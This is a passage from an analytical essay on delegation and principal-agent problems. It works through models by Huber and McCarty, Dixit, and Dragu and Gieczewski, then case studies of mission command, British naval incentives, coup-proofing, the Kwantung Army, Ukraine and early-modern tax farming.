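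Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, derives a similar trade-off from the subordinate's prospects after the dictator falls. A capable minister who can expect the next regime to employ him has less to lose and less reason to protect the present one. This version doesn't require the minister to be good at judging plots.

### Officials who can't control the result

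Egorov and Sonin's dictator could choose a capable subordinate, but many governments can't get capable officials, at least not soon. In *Bureaucratic Capacity and Legislative Performance*, the political scientists Huber and McCarty modelled officials of varying competence, which they call capacity. In one of their examples, a senior official tries to limit imports of a product, but his agents at the docks let in too much or too little. Politicians see how much came in, but not how much he tried to let in. He may therefore be punished even if he meant to obey the law, or escape punishment even if he didn't.

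Suppose the minister wants 40 shiploads and the customs chief wants 60. The number that arrives can differ from the chief's target by up to 20 in either direction, with small errors more likely than large ones. His loss is the squared distance between his target and 60, plus, if imports exceed the legal maximum, an expected penalty of 400 (the penalty times the chance that he is caught). To be certain of obeying a maximum of 50, he would have to aim for 30, which is so far from what he wants that he risks the penalty instead. A less capable chief, whose errors run up to 40, would have to aim for 10.

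| Legal maximum | Target if errors run up to 20 | Target if errors run up to 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 53.3 | 55.6 |
| 55 | 51.7 | 55.0 |
| 50 | 50.0 | 55.7 |
| 45 | 55.0 | 56.4 |

Tightening the law works up to a point, then has the opposite effect. Once the maximum is so low that the chief will probably exceed it anyway, holding back a little hardly improves his chances of complying, and he moves back towards 60. Even at the best maximum, he breaks the law half the time. For penalties that aren't too large, the law can move him at most π/(2Ω) from what he wants, where π is the expected penalty and Ω is his largest error. This formula leaves out Huber and McCarty's allowance for courts or a president changing the result afterwards. Doubling the errors halves this shift, from 10 shiploads to 5, because each shipload he holds back then does less to reduce his chance of breaking the law.

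Huber and McCarty call this the compliance effect. It adds to the direct loss from bad implementation, which they call the efficiency effect.

Some of the standard results on delegation fail here. In the flood example, an engineer who misjudged how much to spend deserved less discretion. Here the minister does best to set a higher maximum for the less capable chief (55) than for the capable one (50), because a tighter law would only make the less capable chief comply less. This is a problem for Fukuyama's advice that weak states should limit their officials' discretion, because that advice assumes the officials can keep within the limits.

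Polga-Hecimovich (2013) notes in *Bureaucratic Circumvention* that the ally principle also fails in Huber and McCarty's work on weak administrations. Suppose another chief with errors of up to 20 wants only 55 shiploads. The law can move him by 10 as well, so the best maximum to set for him is 45. Contrary to the usual result, the official whose aims are closer to the minister's gets less room than the one who disagrees with her more. She would still rather employ the closer one, as the principle also predicts, but Jo (2010) found in *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure* that a principal who delegates to a whole hierarchy, rather than to one person, is often better off with non-allies.

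The compliance effect depends on the penalty being the same for small and large violations. If the fine rose with every shipload over the maximum, a lower maximum would never make the chief aim higher, and larger errors wouldn't reduce how far the law could shift his target. Huber and McCarty also assume that politicians know as much as officials about which policies would work. This removes the main reason for delegating in the flood example, so their results probably fit customs posts and pension offices better than central banks.

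#### Why politicians may not reform

In *Bureaucratic capacity, delegation, and political reform* (2004), Huber and McCarty concluded that politicians in countries with weak administrations are trapped, because they have little incentive to reform either the bureaucracy or institutions such as the courts. The customs example suggests how this could happen. Court reform gains the minister less control when officials are less capable. If better courts raised the expected penalty from 400 to 500, the capable chief would move by another 2.5 shiploads, but the less capable one by only 1.25. The first steps of training also bring the least control. Cutting the largest error from 80 to 70 would give the minister less than half a shipload of additional control, while cutting it from 30 to 20 would give her another 3.3 shiploads.

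But those first steps improve accuracy the most. The average squared error is Ω²/6, which falls by 250 when the largest error goes from 80 to 70 and by only 83 when it goes from 30 to 20. Huber and McCarty also write in the chapter that politicians "should always prefer high capacity bureaucrats". Both claims can be true if politicians want a capable civil service but don't want to pay for it. The trap then depends at least partly on their aims and time horizon. Politicians have little reason to start training if they expect to lose office before it produces results, or if they use government jobs as patronage. Even with a weak compliance effect, a politician who expects to govern for twenty years and wants the customs service to work has a good reason to start.

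The United States began to reform its bureaucracy with the Civil Service Reform Act of 1883. Huber and McCarty report that Congress made about 240 changes to the federal code per two-year term in the decade before the act and about 340 in the decade after. The average had passed 1,300 by about 1920, when the reform covered 80 per cent of federal employees. They say this isn't hard evidence. The reform covered only a fifth of federal employees after ten years, so it can hardly explain much of the early rise.

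A politician can also bypass the administration instead of reforming it. Polga-Hecimovich studied more than 35,000 presidential decrees in Latin America and found that presidents more often gave work to new agencies, the armed forces or outside contractors when the existing agency was weak or the policy was important. In the 1950s, for example, Brazil's President Kubitschek set up executive groups that reported directly to him.

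Polga-Hecimovich's model adds squared bias and error variance, as in the flood example, plus a penalty for bypassing the ministry that counts less for more important policies. Suppose the ministry has b = 0.1 and s = 0.4, giving an expected loss of 0.17, and the army has b = 0.2 and s = 0.2, giving 0.08. If the penalty for using the army is 0.1, its total is 0.18, so the president leaves a routine policy with the ministry. For a policy twice as important, the penalty counts half as much and the army's total falls to 0.13, so he uses the army. Using the army can be sensible each time and still leave the ministry as weak as before and the president less dependent on it.

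### Rulers who begrudge their officials a share

The politicians in Huber and McCarty's model care about policy. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1993 that even a ruler who only wants money would look after his subjects if he were secure in power, because he could take more from a richer population. In *Predatory States and Failing States*, Dixit (2006) asked what happens when such a ruler has to work through officials who know more than he does.

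Suppose a ruler has equal numbers of provinces with easy and hard ground, and only the local official knows which kind a province has. A road costs 1 to build on easy ground and 3 on hard ground, and q roads in a province are worth 6q − q²/2 to the people who use them. The ruler takes all of that value in fees. If he knew the ground, he would order five roads in each easy province and three in each hard one, because any further road would cost more than it was worth. Dixit agrees with Olson that even a predatory ruler provides the efficient amount if he has full information and no money is wasted in transfers.

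Without that information, an official on easy ground can claim that it is hard, collect 9 for three roads and spend 3. To make him report truthfully, the ruler has to let him keep at least 6. Economists call this a rent, and it shrinks if the ruler orders fewer roads in hard provinces, because lying then gains the official less. If the ruler orders one road there instead of three, the rent falls from 6 to 2, and the net value of the roads in a hard province falls from 4.5 to 2.5. For each pair of one easy and one hard province, the ruler saves 4 and loses 2, so he builds one road in the hard province even though three would be worth building. Some economic historians give a related explanation for the low taxes of imperial China, as a response to officials the emperor couldn't control.

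A fully benevolent ruler who could move money around without waste would order three roads even without the information, because he doesn't care who ends up with the 6. A predatory ruler does care, which is why Dixit expects predatory states to provide fewer public goods.

The result depends on what the ruler can observe. If he sees the fees but not the roads, a predatory ruler does best with officials who care little about the public, and a generous one with officials who care a lot. Dixit suggests that bureaucracies in failing states may have lost their professional ethic because their rulers wanted them to. If the ruler sees only the money sent to the capital, the official builds the efficient number of roads and charges the public as much as he can. So poorer monitoring can lead to better roads, though the people using them may be no better off.

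Dixit takes the ruler's motives as given and doesn't model how he came to power or how long he will last. In practice, roads may affect how long he lasts. Dixit repeats a story that Mobutu, the longtime dictator of Zaire, advised a fellow dictator never to build roads because they would make it easier for his enemies to reach the capital. A ruler who thinks this way will underprovide roads even if his officials are perfectly honest. He may do so even if he expects a long reign, because he may expect it to be long only if he doesn't build them.

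### When officials refuse

A ruler who needs other people to carry out his orders gives them the chance to disobey. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, was the largest in the world relative to population. On 8 October, as protests spread, the East German leader Erich Honecker and his minister for state security, Erich Mielke, ordered the Stasi to arrest large numbers of people and hold them indefinitely. Local Stasi offices ignored the order, according to *Strength in Numbers?* (Dragu and Gieczewski 2024), which relies on a single history by John Koehler.

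Dragu and Gieczewski explain such failures by corruption and other agency problems. In their model a ruler with wealth W gives a security service a budget B. The service spends S on security and pockets the rest, and the ruler can neither see nor punish this. He survives with probability αS, where α is the service's competence. If he falls, the service loses a fraction γ of what it pocketed. It therefore chooses S to maximise

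(B − S)(1 − γ + γαS), which gives S = B/2 − (1 − γ)/(2αγ), or zero if that is negative.

With W = 1, α = 1 and all the service's wealth tied to the regime (γ = 1), the ruler's best budget is 0.5, of which 0.25 goes to security. If the service can keep a fifth of its money safe abroad (γ = 0.8), the ruler raises the budget to 0.625, but only 0.19 goes to security. The budget is a quarter larger but provides a quarter less protection, which is why Dragu and Gieczewski warn against measuring repressive capacity by budgets.

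The budget rises only if the ruler wants to keep money for himself. If he cared only about survival, he would hand over everything in both cases, so protection would still fall but the budget would not rise. The model also covers only a single crisis. A ruler with more time could test the service on smaller jobs, though Dragu and Gieczewski note that subordinates in autocracies tend to hide failures and that rulers rarely need their full force until it is too late to repair it.

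Competence only helps the ruler in this model. A more capable service protects him better with the same money and also chooses to steal less, because its spending does more to protect what it has stolen. Egorov and Sonin reached the opposite conclusion because their vizier can join a plot. So a ruler should fear competent subordinates if he expects them to replace him rather than steal from him.

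The Stasi's refusal doesn't fit the model especially well, because its officers presumably had a lot to lose if the regime fell, which should have made them work harder to save it. Another explanation is that each officer weighed the punishment he risked by refusing against the one he risked by obeying. Let q be the chance that the regime survives, R his punishment if he refuses and it survives, and J his punishment from its successors if he makes the arrests and it falls. If we ignore conscience and the small effect of his own choice on the outcome, he obeys only if qR is greater than (1 − q)J. When the punishments are equal, he obeys if he thinks the regime will probably survive.

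But q depends on what the other offices do. The regime looks safe while each office obeys because it expects the rest to obey, but all of them hold back if each expects the others to. An apparatus can therefore be feared for decades and then stop working within a week, without any change in its staff or budget. Dragu and Gieczewski's account does not show what the officers were thinking, and some may simply have been unwilling to lock up their neighbours.

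A ruler can reduce the risk of disobedience by relying on fewer people, or on machines that cannot refuse orders. Whether his subjects should welcome that depends on what he wants to do. Subordinates' ability to ignore orders protected East German protesters in 1989, but in another country it might let a tax office ignore a reforming government. Dixit, citing a history of government, notes that Louis XIV, supposedly an absolute monarch, had some 60,000 lower officials whom he couldn't dismiss and who were in practice independent of him.

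## Case studies of armies

Soldiers and management writers have long treated the German army's defeat of France in six weeks in 1940 as the classic example of successful delegation. The Germans called their method Auftragstaktik, which English-speaking armies translate as mission command. Leaving the choice of means to subordinates lets an army use their knowledge. But an officer can also use that discretion to avoid fighting, or to start a war his government doesn't want.

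### The Prussian origins

In October 1806 Napoleon's army defeated the Prussians at Jena and Auerstedt. His headquarters commanded eight corps directly, each with its own staff, artillery and supplies. *The "Virtual Corporation" and Army Organization* (Fukuyama and Shulsky, 1997), a RAND Corporation study for the US Army, reports that he failed to give orders to two of them on the day of Jena. He learned only afterwards that a third, under Marshal Davout, had beaten the main Prussian army at Auerstedt. His marshals could fight without him, but none would serve under another marshal. When his nephew Napoleon III went to war with Prussia in 1870, he also put eight corps directly under his headquarters, and found that he couldn't control so many.

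*Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, an Australian Army journal article that draws on German studies by Stephan Leistenschneider and Marco Sigg, dates the decisive step toward mission command to December 1858, when Prince William, the regent of Prussia, ordered his generals to stop intervening too early in their subordinates' work. He argued that interference took the joy out of service and kept junior officers from learning to act alone. It also kept the generals doing their previous jobs instead of learning their present ones. Many accounts instead trace mission command to the reforms that Gerhard von Scharnhorst and his colleagues made after the defeat of 1806. Those reforms did make the army more open to new ideas.

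Prince Friedrich Karl, one of William's corps commanders, enthusiastically took up the order. He told a story about a staff officer who had calmly carried out an order. A general then told the officer that the king had made him a staff officer so that he would know when to disobey.

New weapons made the change more urgent. Breech-loading rifles forced infantry to give up dense columns and fight in smaller groups, so more depended on officers in the middle and lower ranks. In 1870 a directive of less than a page from the general staff under Helmuth von Moltke the Elder guided about 200,000 men for four days. Young officers often went to help neighbouring units without waiting for orders, and sometimes made up for their superiors' mistakes. But some commanders suppressed such initiative, and some subordinates didn't want it. On the eve of the battle of Gravelotte, General von Goeben wrote that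 he kept having to tell his generals to act independently.

A group of officers known as the normal-tacticians opposed the new method. They reasonably objected that an infantry attack needs many units to fire on the same place at the same time. If every captain chooses his own formation and route, the attack may fail even if each choice is sensible. The flood example omits this problem because it has only one engineer. The normal-tacticians wanted the whole army to drill a few standard forms of attack, with little room for variation. The army decided against them in its 1888 manual, but the dispute continued until after the turn of the century.

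### Intent, training and honest mistakes

Mission command lets subordinates depart from their orders to serve their commander's purpose, but not to do as they like. Suppose a lieutenant is ordered to take a village so that his division can use its bridge. If he finds the bridge destroyed and another one intact a kilometre away, he should take the other bridge, but he can only work that out if he knows why his general wanted the village. Hayek similarly argued that the man on the spot needs to know about more than his immediate surroundings to decide well. Martin Sonnenberger, whom Vandergriff quotes in *How to Develop for Mission Command*, held that a German officer could justify departing from his orders if the situation had fundamentally changed or if he had a higher responsibility to his unit.

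Common training partly answers the normal-tacticians. Officers who have learned to analyse a situation in the same way can guess what their neighbours will do without asking them. Task & Purpose's *What Today's Army Can Learn from the Interwar Navy About Mission Command* describes how the US Navy tried to achieve this between the world wars. Its war college taught every officer a standard procedure for assessing a situation and reaching a decision, but left the decision to him. In the models' terms, such training reduces an officer's errors and probably some of his bias.

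The German army also taught its officers that doing nothing was worse than doing the wrong thing. Suppose an attack has a 60 per cent chance of success, and the army gains 1 if it succeeds and loses 1 if it fails. The attack is worth making for the army, since the expected gain is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. But if the officer gains 1 from success and loses 3 from failure, because failure ends his career, he expects to lose 0.6 by attacking. He therefore stays where he is and reports that the defence was too strong. He will attack only if his loss from failure is less than one and a half times his gain from success.

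Fukuyama and Shulsky call the remedy "freedom to fail". Their example is Ariel Sharon, whose military career survived after he moved his Israeli troops into the Mitla Pass without permission in 1956 and suffered heavy casualties. They also warn that superiors agree much more easily on what counts as a blunder than on what counts as an outstanding achievement. Basing promotion on achievement therefore makes it more subjective and gives officers more room to favour their friends.

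### The storm troops and the campaign of 1940

From 1916 the German army trained storm troop battalions to break the deadlock of trench warfare. The battalions looked for weak places in the enemy's line, passed between strong points and attacked them from the side and rear. They had their own light guns, so they depended less on artillery controlled by a distant headquarters. After successes at Riga, Caporetto and Cambrai in 1917, General Erich Ludendorff built his offensive of March 1918 around their tactics. One of his armies took 7,000 prisoners on the first day, but by 5 April the offensive had stalled.

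The storm troops had advanced faster than their supplies and artillery could follow over the broken ground, and hungry soldiers stopped to loot British stores. Fukuyama and Shulsky consider the failure of communications more important. The units that broke through could report back only by messenger or telephone line, so headquarters didn't learn in time where to send its reserves. The units could find gaps using local knowledge, but they needed those reserves to exploit them.

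By the mid-1930s the Germans had radios that fit in a tank. A headquarters could follow a breakthrough as it happened and send reinforcements, and leading tank units could ask the air force for help without going through the army's higher levels. Headquarters also tried not to burden units with routine paperwork, and collected strength and casualty figures every ten days instead of every day.

French generals had drawn the opposite lesson from the First World War. They thought that massed artillery had won it, and artillery on that scale needed central control. Their infantry was to advance to a fixed line and wait for the guns to move up. France also relied on short-term conscripts, to whom it could give only limited training, while the peace treaty of 1919 had left Germany with a small professional army. The French therefore had less reason to trust junior officers and soldiers with decisions,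 whichever doctrine they preferred. In 1940 the British commander in France nominally had to go through two headquarters to reach the French commander-in-chief, Maurice Gamelin, who relied on the civilian telephone system to contact one of them.

Germany's defeat of France in 1940 is weaker evidence for delegation than it looks. The Allies had sent their best mobile troops into Belgium and the Netherlands, while the main German armoured force came through the Ardennes, further south. After that mistake, a French army that practised mission command might also have lost. The French and German armies also had the same number of levels of command. Fukuyama and Shulsky attribute the difference in practice to culture. In their account, German officers cared less about rank and argued more freely with their superiors.

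Fukuyama and Shulsky credit Germany's organisation with its victories but blame its final defeat on politicians who attempted too much. Blaming the politicians is reasonable as far as it goes, because no system of command could have made up for invading the Soviet Union while Britain was still undefeated. But hardly any result could count against delegation if politicians are always blamed for the defeats. Fukuyama and Shulsky do concede that easy victories may have encouraged the politicians to overreach.

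### Doubts about the German legend

Historians have found much less mission command in the German army than its admirers describe. In Task & Purpose's *Don't Believe All Those Stories About The Germans And Mission Command*, the historian Jonathan Boff calls it a fiction for the army of 1914–18, at least from the division upwards. Supreme headquarters veered between abandoning its subordinates and controlling them closely. It came close to mission command for a few months in 1916, when it let Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria fight the battle of the Somme as he saw fit. Ludendorff then began to intervene, and eventually told front-line divisions where to put individual anti-tank batteries.

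As Aghion and Tirole's model would predict, subordinates grew afraid to tell Ludendorff the truth. He therefore made worse decisions, which led to more failures and gave his subordinates more to hide. Boff traces the problem to the Kaiser, whose erratic use of power left every general insecure about his post. An insecure superior delegates poorly because he may lose his job over a subordinate's mistake.

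This is consistent with the history of the storm troops. Boff accepts that mission command may have worked for platoons and companies, and a battalion can have plenty of freedom inside a trench system while the generals above it have very little. Because freedom can differ this much between levels of command, the claim that "the German army delegated" is too vague to explain anything.

In *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, Sigg studied three German divisions in the Second World War and found little mission command at the lower tactical levels, partly because radio and leading from the front let superiors make decisions on the spot. Senior commanders used it a good deal and often abused it. Some pursued their own plans on the pretext that they had orders "to destroy the enemy". An aim that broad permits almost anything, so stating the intent limits an officer's discretion only if the intent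 is fairly specific.

Selective examples make the case for the German model look stronger than it is. According to a review by the Modern War Institute at West Point, Donald Vandergriff, a leading American advocate of the model, selects his history to suit his argument. A writer who starts with famous victories and then looks for delegation will usually find some, because every large army delegates something. All the armies of the First World War experimented with independent assault units, and Germany, which continued the longest, lost the war.

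A well-documented case can still show that something is possible and how it happened. The offensive of 1918 shows how delegation can fail when reports don't get back to headquarters. But a single case can't show how much delegation improves an army's performance on average. That would require cases of armies that delegated and lost, cases of armies that didn't delegate and won, and a way to adjust for differences in equipment and troop numbers.

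### The US Army after Vietnam

The US Army entered the Second World War with manuals meant to anticipate many situations and regulate them in detail. Its command was still centralised in Vietnam, where President Johnson reportedly picked individual bombing targets, as Fukuyama recalls in The American Interest. After Vietnam, the army turned back to preparing for large land battles and borrowed from the Germans. Under the 1986 edition of FM 100-5, its main operations manual, commanders were to say what they wanted done and usually let their subordinates decide how. According to the manual, this would make operations less precise, but that was better than inaction.

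Fukuyama and Shulsky compared this edition with its 1993 successor and found that the army had become slightly less supportive of delegation. Both editions supported initiative, but the later one placed more weight on the commander's role in directing his soldiers. It called for a subordinate to act freely "particularly when he cannot communicate with his commander", which suggests that this freedom was mainly a fallback for when communication failed.

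The historical examples changed too. The 1986 edition used the example of the platoon leader who seized the Rhine bridge at Remagen in 1945 without orders, because he understood his division commander's aim. The later edition replaced him with Joshua Chamberlain at Gettysburg, whose tactics were daring but who had orders to defend his position.

Both sides of the argument can cite the Gulf War of 1991. On the far left of the coalition's line, the 24th Mechanized Division moved fast to cut off the retreating Iraqi Republican Guard, much as the maneuver doctrine recommended. The neighbouring VII Corps advanced by timetables and fixed lines, and critics accused its commander, Frederick Franks, of letting the Guard escape. His defenders replied that he was trying to keep his own units from firing on one another at night. Both formations defeated the Iraqis they met, but an opponent that weak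 would have lost to either method, so the war can't settle which was better.

Fukuyama and Shulsky thought doctrine was less of a problem than practice, which had stayed centralised for several reasons, some of them good. Several units may need the same aircraft or guns, and someone has to allocate them and make sure they don't hit friendly troops. Supplies and medical evacuation raise similar problems. A small incident in a politically sensitive operation can also become a crisis in Washington, so politicians want to watch such operations closely.

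The other reasons had to do with careers. Many officers told Fukuyama and Shulsky that the army didn't train people properly for independent command, or didn't reward them for it later. The army was shrinking in the 1990s, and promotion boards that had to turn people down could easily reject anyone with a visible mistake. This gave officers a strong private reason to avoid risks they were formally permitted to take. General Dennis Reimer, then the army's chief of staff, complained in 1996 that this "zero defects" attitude toward mistakes kept commanders from reporting candidly on problems in their units.

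Better communications can lead superiors to interfere more by relieving the overload that keeps the principal from interfering in Aghion and Tirole's model. Radio made German delegation more useful in 1940 because headquarters could learn where to send reserves, but it also let superiors decide small matters themselves. Sigg gives this as one reason he found so little mission command at lower levels. Fukuyama and Shulsky expected precise long-range weapons to push the US Army towards more central control for similar reasons.

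More than twenty years later, The Strategy Bridge's *U.S. Army Mission Command at a Crossroads* (2019) concluded that institutional pressures were still keeping the army from adopting the command culture its doctrine described. An NDU Press article (2020) objects that critics usually measure American practice against a German ideal instead of judging it on its own terms. The objection seems right, since the Germans often fell short of that ideal themselves. A better question is whether American units with more discretion do better than similar units with less, and the Gulf War comparison is too crude to answer it.

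### Sea captains beyond the reach of orders

A general who delegates a decision can usually take it back, whereas the British Admiralty in the age of sail often had to delegate. In March 1805 a French fleet escaped from Toulon. Admiral Nelson searched the eastern Mediterranean, crossed the Atlantic to search the Caribbean, and sailed back, but didn't meet the fleet in battle until October, at Trafalgar. Nobody in London could direct such a search, or easily tell afterwards whether a captain had missed the enemy because of bad weather or lack of effort.

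Captains had good reasons to be reluctant to fight warships. It was dangerous and paid less than capturing a merchant ship, which could make a captain rich for life. In *The British Navy Rules* (2002), the economist Douglas Allen argues that Britain won so often because its rules gave captains better incentives to fight, not because it had better ships or training. Panickssery's *Explaining British Naval Dominance During the Age of Sail* summarises the record Allen wants to explain. In the wars of 1793–1815, the British captured or destroyed about five enemy ships for each one they lost, and about thirty for each one lost among the largest warships.

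Suppose that a captain puts the burden of fighting an equal opponent, including the danger, at 10 and the value of his share of the prize at 4. He will fight only if the expected penalty for avoiding battle is more than 6. If he counts disgrace as a loss of 20, the Admiralty needs to catch more than 30 per cent of those who avoid battle. If he counts it as a loss of 60, the Admiralty needs to catch just over 10 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the navy could make up for poor monitoring with heavy penalties.

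The British navy kept more officers than it had ships for and put the spare ones on half pay. This made captains easy to replace and gave them a lot to lose. Captains were promoted by seniority, so one who lived long enough and avoided disgrace would eventually become an admiral. The Articles of War, the navy's code of discipline, required captains to engage any enemy of roughly equal size and allowed a court martial to sentence them to death if they didn't do their utmost. The navy shot Admiral John Byng under this rule in 1757.

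Other rules made shirking easier to detect. A captain couldn't dismiss his lieutenants or his sailing master, and each of them kept a log that the Admiralty could compare with the others. In battle the fleet formed a line so that the admiral, near the middle, could see what each ship was doing. British admirals also tried to stay upwind of the enemy, where a square-rigged ship could hardly sail anywhere except towards the enemy, although its lower gun ports might be under water. The French preferred to stay downwind, where it was easier to leave, and a third of their fleet at Trafalgar never joined the battle.

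So the navy left its captains free to decide where to search and how to handle their ships, but gave them little choice about whether to fight. This limit resembles the spending ceiling in the flood example.

The political scientist Henry Farrell (2005), in *Rum, Sodomy and the Nash*, thinks Allen makes the navy look too well designed. Admirals took a third of their captains' prize money, pursers pocketed part of the stores, and captains had to buy extra gunpowder because the official allowance was so small. Farrell sees these practices as bargains among powerful people, regardless of how they affected fighting. His evidence comes largely from Patrick O'Brian's historical novels, though O'Brian researched them carefully.

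Allen replied in the comments that he had tested his explanation by comparison. Privateers, private raiders who didn't need to fight warships, had no such rules. The navy's system also declined in the 19th century, when steam engines meant that captains could no longer use the wind as an excuse. These comparisons support his account of the fighting rules quite well, but they don't show that every naval custom was efficient, least of all promotion through patronage.

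It is also unclear how much of the British navy's success its rules explain. The economic historians O'Brien and Duran question whether incentives, seamanship and technology together come close to explaining British dominance, and note that by 1815 the navy was the largest in the world. A commenter on Farrell's post added that a large navy could blockade enemy fleets in port, which gave its own crews far more practice at sea. If so, part of the advantage that Allen attributes to incentives came from the navy's size.

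Steam and better signalling made it easier for the Victorian navy to control its captains. The National Interest's *The U.S. Navy Shouldn't Forget the "Rules of the Game"* discusses the historian Andrew Gordon's account of how the service became centralised and taught absolute obedience. In 1893 an admiral in the Mediterranean ordered two columns of battleships to turn towards each other with too little room between them. His second-in-command hesitated and then obeyed, and his ship rammed and sank the admiral's flagship.

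### Armies organised against coups

The Admiralty worried that its captains wouldn't fight, but many dictators have worried more that their officers might turn against them. In Egorov and Sonin's model, such a ruler may prefer a mediocre general. Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015) examines how this fear affects armies in practice. A ruler who fears a coup promotes officers for loyalty, restricts large exercises because they bring troops together, splits up the chain of command and discourages officers from talking to one another. A ruler who mainly fears a foreign enemy does the opposite.

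Talmadge chose her cases to hold some of the usual explanations roughly constant. North and South Vietnam shared a language and much of their culture, and the South had far more American equipment. The communist party in the North firmly controlled its army, so it could promote officers for performance and train them hard. Ngo Dinh Diem, the president of South Vietnam, survived a coup attempt in 1960 and died in another in 1963. He chose commanders for loyalty and bypassed the chain of command, and most of his units fought badly. South Vietnam's 1st Division, which followed better practices than most of the army, also fought better. This counts against the idea that South Vietnamese soldiers simply had no will to fight.

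Iraq's war with Iran from 1980 to 1988 allows a comparison of the same army before and after reform. Saddam Hussein began the war with an army organised to protect him, and it performed poorly. After Iran took the Faw peninsula in 1986, he promoted more capable officers, let his generals plan operations and had an enlarged Republican Guard rehearse them at length. The Iraqis retook Faw in about two days in April 1988. Iran's new revolutionary government, which had purged the Shah's officers and built up the Revolutionary Guards as a separate force, never made a comparable change.

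Because Iraq kept the same ruler and population, the timing is fairly good evidence that the changes helped. But Iraq also had more weapons by 1988, used poison gas heavily and faced an exhausted opponent. Saddam gave his generals more authority over planning but did not adopt mission command. Their troops carried out closely scripted attacks that they had practised many times. The improvement is therefore better evidence for the value of competent officers and realistic training than for the value of discretion in the lower ranks.

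Statistical studies across countries have found similar results. In wars between states from 1967 to 1999, Ulrich Pilster and Tobias Böhmelt (2011) found that countries that did more coup-proofing than their opponents, by dividing their ground forces among rival organisations, suffered worse losses relative to those they inflicted. Vipin Narang and Talmadge (2018) found that states with such problems between rulers and officers were more likely to lose their wars.

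A country with a fragile government often has poor soldiers and unreliable supplies, and statistical controls account for these only roughly. The studies also examine armies that fought, so they mostly leave out rulers who sacrificed competence because they expected peace and were right. Coup-proofing may therefore serve rulers better than the battlefield results suggest, although it harms their soldiers.

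### The Kwantung Army

Officers can take too much authority without wanting to replace their government. The Kwantung Army guarded a Japanese-owned railway in Manchuria, in north-eastern China. On 18 September 1931 some of its officers set off an explosion on the line near Mukden, blamed it on the Chinese and used it as a pretext to start seizing the region. (Fukuyama, in The American Interest, dates this to 1933.) The cabinet in Tokyo announced that it wanted to contain the incident, but the army kept advancing. The Japanese commander in Korea sent troops to help before the emperor had authorised it. The cabinet fell in December, and by the following March the army had set up a puppet state.

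Tokyo still had the formal power to stop the army, as in Aghion and Tirole's contingent delegation. But by the time the ministers could act, stopping the army would have meant giving up conquered land against the wishes of an enthusiastic public, and perhaps facing a mutiny. The threat to intervene was weak because the officers could make intervention difficult before anyone had decided on it.

The leading Japanese plotters went on to higher posts, and other officers must have noticed. Sharon also kept his career after acting without permission, but he had gone too far in a battle his government had chosen to fight, whereas the Japanese officers chose the war themselves. An army that wants initiative has to forgive some unauthorised decisions about how to pursue its goals. To keep control, it also has to punish officers who choose the goals without authority, even when they succeed.

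### Ukraine and Russia

When Ukraine stopped the Russian advance on Kyiv in 2022, many commentators credited its junior leaders, who improvised while Russian units waited for orders. This explanation is partly true. Western instructors had been encouraging Ukrainian officers and sergeants to take initiative since 2014. Many Russian soldiers learned only shortly before the invasion that they were going to war, so they couldn't have known its purpose well enough to improvise.

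But the Russians had also planned for little resistance and spread their troops over several fronts, while the Ukrainians were defending their homes with the help of Western intelligence and weapons. Any of these factors might have been enough to save Kyiv. Ukraine, too, had inherited Soviet habits of command, and its officers have often complained about superiors who interfere in small matters and punish retreat.

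Later events fit this account less well. In 2023 Ukrainian brigades trained in the West attacked in the south and failed to break through deep minefields and prepared defences. Platoons could not have cleared the mines by taking more initiative. In 2025 Ukraine began replacing its temporary groupings of brigades with permanent corps. Brigades had been moving between headquarters, often under commanders who didn't know them, which made it hard to build the familiarity that mission command depends on. The reform addressed coordination above the brigade, which delegating more decisions would have done little to improve.

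Meanwhile, the Russians came to rely more on groups of a few men who slip between Ukrainian positions, much as the storm troops did. We can't infer from this similarity how much these men decide for themselves. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds estimated in a 2025 report for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research institute, that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. Small drones also send live video to headquarters on both sides, so a brigade commander can watch a single squad and tell it which trench to enter.

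Delegation probably explains part of Ukraine's early success, but the outcome alone is not enough to determine how much. A fair test would compare Ukrainian brigades with similar equipment on similar ground, and measure beforehand how much their battalion commanders could decide without asking their superiors.

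## Case studies of tax collectors and distant officials

A customs collector in a distant port knows how much cargo came in and how hard he searched for undeclared goods, while the treasury sees only the money he sends. For centuries, many states dealt with this by selling the right to collect a tax for a fixed payment, a practice called tax farming. The buyer, or tax farmer, kept whatever he collected above that payment.

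### How tax farming works

Suppose a port yields 120 in customs if the collector works hard and 90 if he is slack. He would need 10 to make up for the effort of working hard, and he could earn 10 in another job. If several people who know the port bid for the right to collect, each can offer up to 120 − 10 − 10 = 100, and competition pushes the price close to that. The winner works hard because it brings him another 30, which is more than the 10 he needs to make up for the effort. The state doesn't have to watch him or know what the port can yield.

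A syndicate without rivals may pay only 80. The state could instead hire a collector for 20, which covers his effort and the income he gives up. If nobody checks on him, he takes the 20 and makes little effort.

| Arrangement | What the state keeps |
|---|---|
| Competitive bidding | 100 |
| Lone syndicate | 80 |
| Salaried collector, monitored | 100 minus the cost of monitoring |
| Salaried collector, unmonitored | 90 − 20 = 70 |

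With these numbers, salaried collection never beats competitive bidding, because monitoring always costs something, but it beats the lone syndicate if monitoring costs less than 20. A state therefore has more reason to hire its own collectors when bidding is no longer competitive.

The table leaves out what happens to the taxpayers. A tax farmer with a one-year lease has little reason to care whether merchants go bankrupt after it ends. Suppose he can extort another 15 from them, but this lowers the next year's yield by 25. Bidders who foresee this raise their offers by the 15 they can extort and lower them by the 25 lost to the previous farmer's extortion, so the state gets 90 a year instead of 100. Salaried collection then beats competitive bidding if monitoring costs less than 10. A longer lease would give the farmer a reason to spare the merchants, but the state would hold fewer auctions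 and learn less about what the port is worth. Salaried collectors can extort money too, so hiring them protects taxpayers only if someone monitors them.

*Markets and Hierarchies in Early Modern Tax Systems* (Kiser 1994) analyses the choice between tax farmers and officials as a principal-agent problem. On this view, rulers should farm out the taxes that are hardest to monitor. The French crown farmed its customs, sales taxes and salt tax, whose yields changed with trade, but not the taille, its main tax on persons and property. Similarly, some governments today let local chiefs collect taxes because the chiefs know who can pay.

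### Why England and France gave up auctions

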